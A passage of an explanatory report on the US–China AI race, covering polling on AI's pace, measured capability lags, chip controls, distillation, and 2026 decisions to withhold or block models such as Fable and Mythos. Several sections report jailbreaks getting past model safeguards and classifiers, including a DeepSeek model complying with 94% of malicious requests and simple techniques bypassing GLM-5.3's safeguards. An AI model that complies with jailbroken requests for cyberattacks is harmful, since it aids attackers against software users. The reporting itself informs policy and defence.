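Some organisers also have strong views about the race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that runs its own exercises, published a plan in July 2026 for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, superintelligence would be developed over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In one of the group's exercises, an American government that is unusually competent and worried about AI leads an international agreement to pause. Another gives those qualities to China. People can use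 such exercises to explore how a pause might work once a government wants one, but not to estimate how likely a government is to want one.

### How many Americans think AI is moving too fast

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults polled said AI in the United States was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

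The share was almost the same in February, before the attack on Hugging Face. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* puts it at 63%, with 19% content with the pace and 2% wanting more speed. The similar shares do not rule out that the attack changed some people's minds, since 16% told Pew they were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds.

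The gap between the parties is less consistent. In a YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans gave a similar answer. Republicans may have been following Trump, who had rejected worldwide regulation at the UN two days before AP-NORC's interviews began. But the pollsters used different questions and samples, which could also explain some of the difference.

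AP-NORC also asked what the government should treat as important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

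Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) has a similar result on competition. Of 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. A politician could truthfully say either that 77% think leadership is at least somewhat important or that 56% think it is only somewhat important or less. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 or over were more than twice as likely as those under 30.

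Many of the same people were mistaken about who was ahead. Only 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China, while 36% thought China was more advanced and a third were unsure. Some answers about the race therefore rest on a mistaken belief, which could affect them in different ways. A voter who believes China is already winning may see a pause as surrender, or may think the United States has less of a lead to protect.

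### What happens when the question includes a cost

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between developing AI quickly and developing it carefully. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll on how companies should develop AI. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey done with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) covers a Fox News poll of registered voters in which the faster option mentioned China.

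| Poll | Slower option | Faster option |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, in Axios | Get AI right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later: 77% | Develop quickly, even if that brings mistakes: 23% |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules: 9% |
| Fox News, in Balara | Develop carefully to manage risks to the US: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |

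The slower option won by a wide margin each time, whether or not the faster one mentioned China. But a passing mention is a weak test. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, asked the same people about AI policy twice. At first, 19% preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. That rose to 33% after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, though half still wanted limits on American development. This is better evidence of the effect of wording than a comparison between polls, because the respondents and the question stayed the same.

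When asked directly, a majority of voters surveyed in April 2026 also chose stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Support could fall if the question described China building superintelligence first, which would be a bigger sacrifice than possibly losing the lead.

None of these questions distinguished a joint slowdown from a unilateral one, which is the distinction that matters most in a trust dilemma. A person who chose "slower" might have meant together with China or whatever China does. The polls also asked Americans about American policy, so they did not measure what people in China want or whether either public would support an international agency with inspectors.

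Questions about danger are just as sensitive to wording. TIME reported in 2024 that the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, had found that 83% of Americans believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that a smaller majority agreed AI could threaten civilisation. Roussel and colleagues cite another 2023 survey in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. People can agree that something could happen without worrying about it, and extinction is more extreme than a catastrophic event.

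Roussel and colleagues also cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable, and say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and the statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no drawback to waiting. Still, organisations that don't campaign for a ban have found similar results, including Gallup, whose polling partner is more interested in American competitiveness than in a pause.

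Public opinion has not yet turned into policy. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said that it had done too much. Trump nonetheless opposes slowing down, citing China. In the AP-NORC poll, two-thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but only 23% thought the Democrats would do a better job, compared with 21% for the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party. A president may therefore lose few votes by ignoring the majority on AI.

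### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers know more than the public about how the technology works, but they disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Roussel and colleagues based their assumed 15% risk on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers. Depending on the question, at most about half of them saw a 10% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome. Median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5%, while the estimate for bad and extremely bad outcomes combined was 31% in an earlier survey. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what counts as a disaster.

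These numbers are judgements about something that has never happened, and expertise in building AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting its effects. They still help explain the politics, because a government that consulted researchers could cite their serious concern to justify a slowdown or their disagreement to justify carrying on.

A researcher's estimate of the danger also doesn't show which international rules they would support. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe might want a treaty with China, or might equally want the most careful American lab to develop advanced AI first.

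## How far apart US and Chinese models are, and how capabilities spread

The time a careful American lab can spend on precautions and still build advanced AI first depends on how closely Chinese developers follow. Analysts usually measure the gap in months. They take the trailing side's best score on a set of tests, find when the leading side first had a model that scored as well, and count the time since then.

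### Counting the months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) says Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, and using that date instead gives a lag of 52 days.

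Raschka compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results because the best open-weight models are Chinese (the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind). But this method would miss a Chinese lab that kept its strongest model closed, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese labs seem to be moving toward closed models.

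Other analysts have applied the same idea to different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), matches open models with older closed ones that did equally well at cyberattacks. The US government's CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

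| Source | Trailing model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

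CAISI uses a method from the statistics of exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability and difficulty match. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

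### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. The company chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance. The choice matters because the gap varies widely between tasks. DeepSeek's model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on all three mathematics competitions. It did much worse at translating programs between programming languages (44% against 60%), at abstract puzzles (46% against 63%) and at hacking challenges (32% against 46%).

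CAISI had kept the program-translation test private. Developers can train a model towards a public test, and its questions can also get into training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on LessWrong, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Training towards public tests may not explain all of the difference, since the private benchmarks may also test different skills.

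A single model can be ahead on one test and behind on another. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release upset estimates of a 6-to-12-month American lead. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading models were able to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On Raschka's general index, K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights.

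Two indexes from the same company can rank the same models differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch on the index that Willison cites, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53, but the two models were level on the index that Raschka uses.

All these estimates leave out models that labs have built but not released. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American labs wait longer than Chinese labs to release finished models, the real American lead is longer than the lead between released models.

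It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap has fallen since most of 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The best Chinese models probably trail by three or four months on general tests and by about half a year on cyberattacks.

### How a capability reaches other developers

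Releasing a model's weights openly spreads its capabilities fastest, because anyone can immediately download the model and run it cheaply. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was no longer possible to confine offensive cyber skills to well-meaning users. Kimi K3's results a month later suggest that his claim was premature. By September, though, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks on its own, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Lee and Barry also rank GLM-5.3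 as the best open-weight model in cyber capabilities.

A shortage of chips may encourage developers to publish weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines.

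Distillation might explain how Chinese labs keep up with the leading American models, which are closed and so cannot spread through open weights. Anthropic accuses labs in China of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of American models. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. This evidence suggests that distillation is common, but it does not show how much of any model's ability comes from it.

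The dispute over Moonshot shows how hard that is to establish. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder argued that the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. The results might fit it, because American labs block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a competitor that trained on their models' answers would see few examples of such help. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber skills or had tuned its model to popular tests.

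In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei suggested a more direct check, which was to collect many answers from both models and test statistically whether they share mannerisms. Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law is unclear.

Published research and independent discovery spread methods rather than finished models. Amodei estimated in the interview that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, so a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $25 million in a year. He also said Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could train models well on chips with slow connections, as DeepSeek later did. Keeping such a method secret may therefore delay a competitor without stopping it. Epoch AI found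 in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, though it is hard to tell how much of that progress came from published papers.

Theft would transfer the most capability at once, because a thief who copied a lab's weights could take models the lab had never released. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived. The extent of espionage is hard to measure because successful thieves have good reason to hide it.

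### Who may use the chips

A developer also needs chips, which are much harder to copy than methods. In October 2022, the US restricted exports of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. The H800 had slower connections, so Chinese companies could buy it until the US government closed that loophole in 2023. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

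China cannot yet make up the shortage on its own. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Nvidia replies that export controls send customers to Huawei and so help it improve. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but expects the most important period to be over by 2030.

Smuggled chips offset part of the shortage. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that export controls were never likely to stop a company from getting the roughly 50,000 chips that DeepSeek was thought to have. He thought they could stop it from getting a million, because a purchase that large would be hard to hide.

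Chinese companies have also rented American chips abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on controlled chips in data centres in South-East Asia. The controls did not prevent this because they covered chip sales but not remote access.

That changed on 19 November 2026, when the US began requiring a licence for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that provide Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cited unnamed sources who said that if Moonshot completely lost access to this computing power, it would expect to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now.

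The effect could be large because a lab's lag grows every day until its next release. If Moonshot started two months behind and released a major model every six months, its lag would peak at about eight months. With a year between releases, it would peak at 14 months, or more if the shortage also made each new model weaker. But the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, and other Chinese labs might release something better in the meantime.

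A rough calculation suggests that Chinese labs already do better than their chips alone would allow. The UN panel's estimates imply that the United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls fourfold a year, and both countries learn new methods at the same time, a developer with a fifth of the computing power needs about 14 months to match the leader. The measured lag is roughly three to eight months. Distillation, smuggling and rented chips may explain some of the difference. American companies also divide their chips among several competing labs and many customers, which may explain some of it too.

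Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The same calculation then gives a lag of about 21 months, which is within the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

### What a lead can buy

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said he wants the United States to be ahead of China so that it has time to work on safety. If the two countries are level, he argued, both will keep going because AI has so much economic and military value. With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months on safety and still be ahead. He prefers to gain that lead by holding China back with export controls, because hurrying would leave less time for care, though he admitted that the plan "may be futile".

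Anthropic illustrated the argument with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and it has more influence over Chinese safety practices. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that so close a race would push companies to release models without proper checks and make governments reluctant to regulate.

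Anthropic benefits commercially if its Chinese competitors are weaker, and much of its safety evidence is about Chinese labs. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In a CAISI test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but not the claim that American labs would take more if they were further ahead. American models were already months ahead in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

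In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a country's own interest, even if AGI would give its owner lasting dominance. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a race makes loss of control and war more likely, and they also warn of catastrophic misuse. Racing also gives the rival a reason to race. It might make sense if the rival were certain to race anyway, but they consider that implausible.

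Their argument applies only partly to Amodei's plan. They count slowing a competitor as one of the aims of racing, so their criticism covers export controls. But they also define racing as refusing to slow oneself down, and Amodei proposes to slow down once the lead is long enough.

Rendall and colleagues respond more directly to the idea of using a lead to work on safety, focusing on the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's version. They doubt that China would do nothing while the United States approached superintelligence, since China might attack first. They also doubt that the American government would use the lead for safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

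They also question whether China is racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that benefit from it. Chinese labs' small lag does not prove that China is racing, because a company can stay close to the frontier simply to win customers. But if China is not racing, an American campaign to stay ahead could lead it to start.

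Amodei's plan also needs a longer lead than the United States has. Six months is a quarter of a two-year lead, but a quarter of the present lead would be about three weeks by Raschka's estimate or two months by CAISI's. If American labs stopped for six months and Chinese labs kept up their pace, the Chinese labs could be ahead on general tests after about three months. In practice, a pause might shrink the lead by less than that, because labs that rely on distillation would have no new American models to copy.

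A lead of a few months has been useful against misuse. Before comparable models became widely available, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Fasano and colleagues count about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and their report on GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's model safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

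But finding flaws early is not enough if repairs reach users slowly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could use them to find the flaws.

It is less clear how much a few months would help prevent loss of control. Defenders can count the flaws they have repaired, but nobody knows how much research it would take to keep a superintelligent system under control. Slowing the development of more capable models would also slow safety research if researchers learn to control advanced AI mainly by studying those models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this difficulty, and supporters of racing use it as an argument for speed.

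Several American companies share the lead over China. In October, Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on the index that Willison cites. An American lab that paused alone could lose customers to another American lab within weeks, no matter how far behind China was.

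## Decisions to withhold, release and block models

American labs held back several finished models in 2026, even though customers can switch quickly to a competitor. The US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models days after their release. These decisions are more direct evidence of how competition affects access to new capabilities than theoretical models or polls.

### Reasons to hold back and reasons to release

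Developers withhold a model mainly because they fear misuse or distillation, face government pressure, or want to give defenders time to fix the flaws the model can find. They may also lack the computing power to serve everyone who would pay.

Releasing the best model attracts investors and staff as well as customers. A lab that trails the leaders loses less revenue by giving its model away, since customers would pay less for a second-best product. Such a lab may gain more from wide adoption than from fees.

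These motives should lead to different decisions. A lab that worries mainly about cyberattacks would restrict its models' hacking abilities and sell everything else. A lab that fears distillation would want wider limits, because a rival can train its own model on ordinary answers about programming or finance. If government pressure matters most, release dates would follow officials' decisions.

### Mythos Preview

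On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

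Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use. None of the named launch partners was Chinese, and Anthropic already barred people in China from using its products.

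Anthropic said it restricted access to give defenders a head start. It expected other developers, including some who might not be careful, to have models with similar skills before long. Competition was therefore part of the case for restricting access, because a head start is useful only if others are about to catch up. Anthropic also argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

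Anthropic's choice of partners is some evidence that it meant what it said. Several of them, including Google, build competing models, and a lab that mainly feared being copied at home probably wouldn't have started with them. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, also argued in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare.

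Restricting the model also had commercial advantages. It brought publicity and limited demand for a model that was expensive to use. After the free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent and $125 per million received.

### One model, two versions

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a successor, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, with safeguards that Anthropic kept in Fable but partly removed from Mythos.

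Fable's main safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, but they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The classifiers also looked for attempts at distillation. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they looked for requests about building cutting-edge AI as well. Fable's safeguards therefore protected Anthropic's lead as well as the public. Anthropic said it blocked distillation because a copied model might lack safeguards, but blocking it would also have made commercial sense.

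Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking too much. The new models cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

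### The order of 12 June

Fable was available to the public for three days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened from unnamed sources on both sides. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat".

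According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

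The US government used export controls for the first time to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using, Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence. The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

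It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Users get answers but never see the weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that distillation lets users extract the technology itself. But the rules on sharing software with foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes recover the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

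### Four accounts of the cause

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed controls.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the examples in Amazon's report. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the report's only demonstration of an attack.

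*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a source who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this in conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Albergotti could not establish how the government had learned of the suspected access or which group was involved.

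Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said no such review was required.

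Sacks and Anthropic agree that a reported jailbreak came first, but differ mainly over how serious it was. Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence on that point. The company had an obvious interest in the result, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, also read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". Anthropic says CAISI's researchers also tested the original and improved safeguards and found both extremely strong.

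The letter cannot settle the matter, because Commerce gave no details of its concern. The suspicion about China would explain why the government used export controls, but not why it also cut off allies. Export controls may simply have been the quickest legal tool available.

Amazon's role is equally hard to interpret because it develops competing models but is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. Nolan cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable, so Amazon may not have set out to stop a competitor's product.

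### How access returned

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, though Fable remained blocked. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

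On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved partners, as it had been before the order, but Anthropic now coordinated with the government on which partners to add.

Lutnick said he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including looking for and addressing security risks, according to DW. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for their research.

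Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to settle. It had recently filed to go public and was competing with OpenAI to do so first, and investors might hesitate to buy shares in a company whose main product the government could turn off. The government's reasons for relenting are less clear. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* lists how much competitive pressure mattered as one of the open questions.

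The shutdown also mattered to the race for users abroad. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Politicians in France and Britain called for more domestic AI capacity. Users can also avoid being cut off by using open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

### A voluntary system with pressure behind it

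The White House had been working on a formal process for testing new models since before Fable's release. According to Lawfare, it invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some were already on their way. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, explaining that he did not want to endanger that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks had all spoken to him in the previous day.

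On 2 June, Trump signed a revised executive order on AI. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it. The signed order cut this to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up secret tests of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get it early.

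The order on Fable came ten days later. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". When a member of Congress asked Kessler what would make the next lab cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

OpenAI came under pressure next, when two White House offices asked it in late June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release. OpenAI gave officials the names of customers, and about 20 government-approved companies got access first.

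OpenAI's own rules did not require such a narrow launch. The company rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, and GPT-5.6 had not reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In tests on the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but could not produce a working one, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI told the government that it did not want to release models this narrowly in the long term.

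Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the limits ended in early July. A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need permission. That was formally true, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model.

Competition with China gave the administration reasons both to avoid slowing American AI companies and to restrict their models. In May, Trump postponed a voluntary testing scheme because of that competition. By late June, his government had blocked one American lab's models and delayed another's, partly because foreign adversaries might use them.

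### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon sought fewer restrictions on its own use of Anthropic's models, asking for contract terms that would allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it did not want the models to help with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that affects its work with defence contractors.

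Courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

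That argument makes a safety feature, the lab's ability to cut off a dangerous user, look like a weakness. A military customer may worry that the lab could also cut off its access during a war. A state that depended on foreign models would have even more reason to worry, and so more reason to build its own models or download ones it could run itself.

Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order on Fable. The timing gave people reason to suspect a link, but no public document establishes one.

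### Restricted access in the autumn

By autumn, restricted access had become a regular way to sell the strongest capabilities. On 6 October Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the tier called Specialized Access. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as two versions of one model. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

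OpenAI restricts functions within a single model. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Delaying development goes further than withholding a finished model because it also slows the lab's own progress.

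OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got it first, and other paying customers were to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Users could ask it to do defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but not to write attacks. Trusted Daybreak users would get more advanced functions later (Android Central, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt harmless tasks, including ones unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

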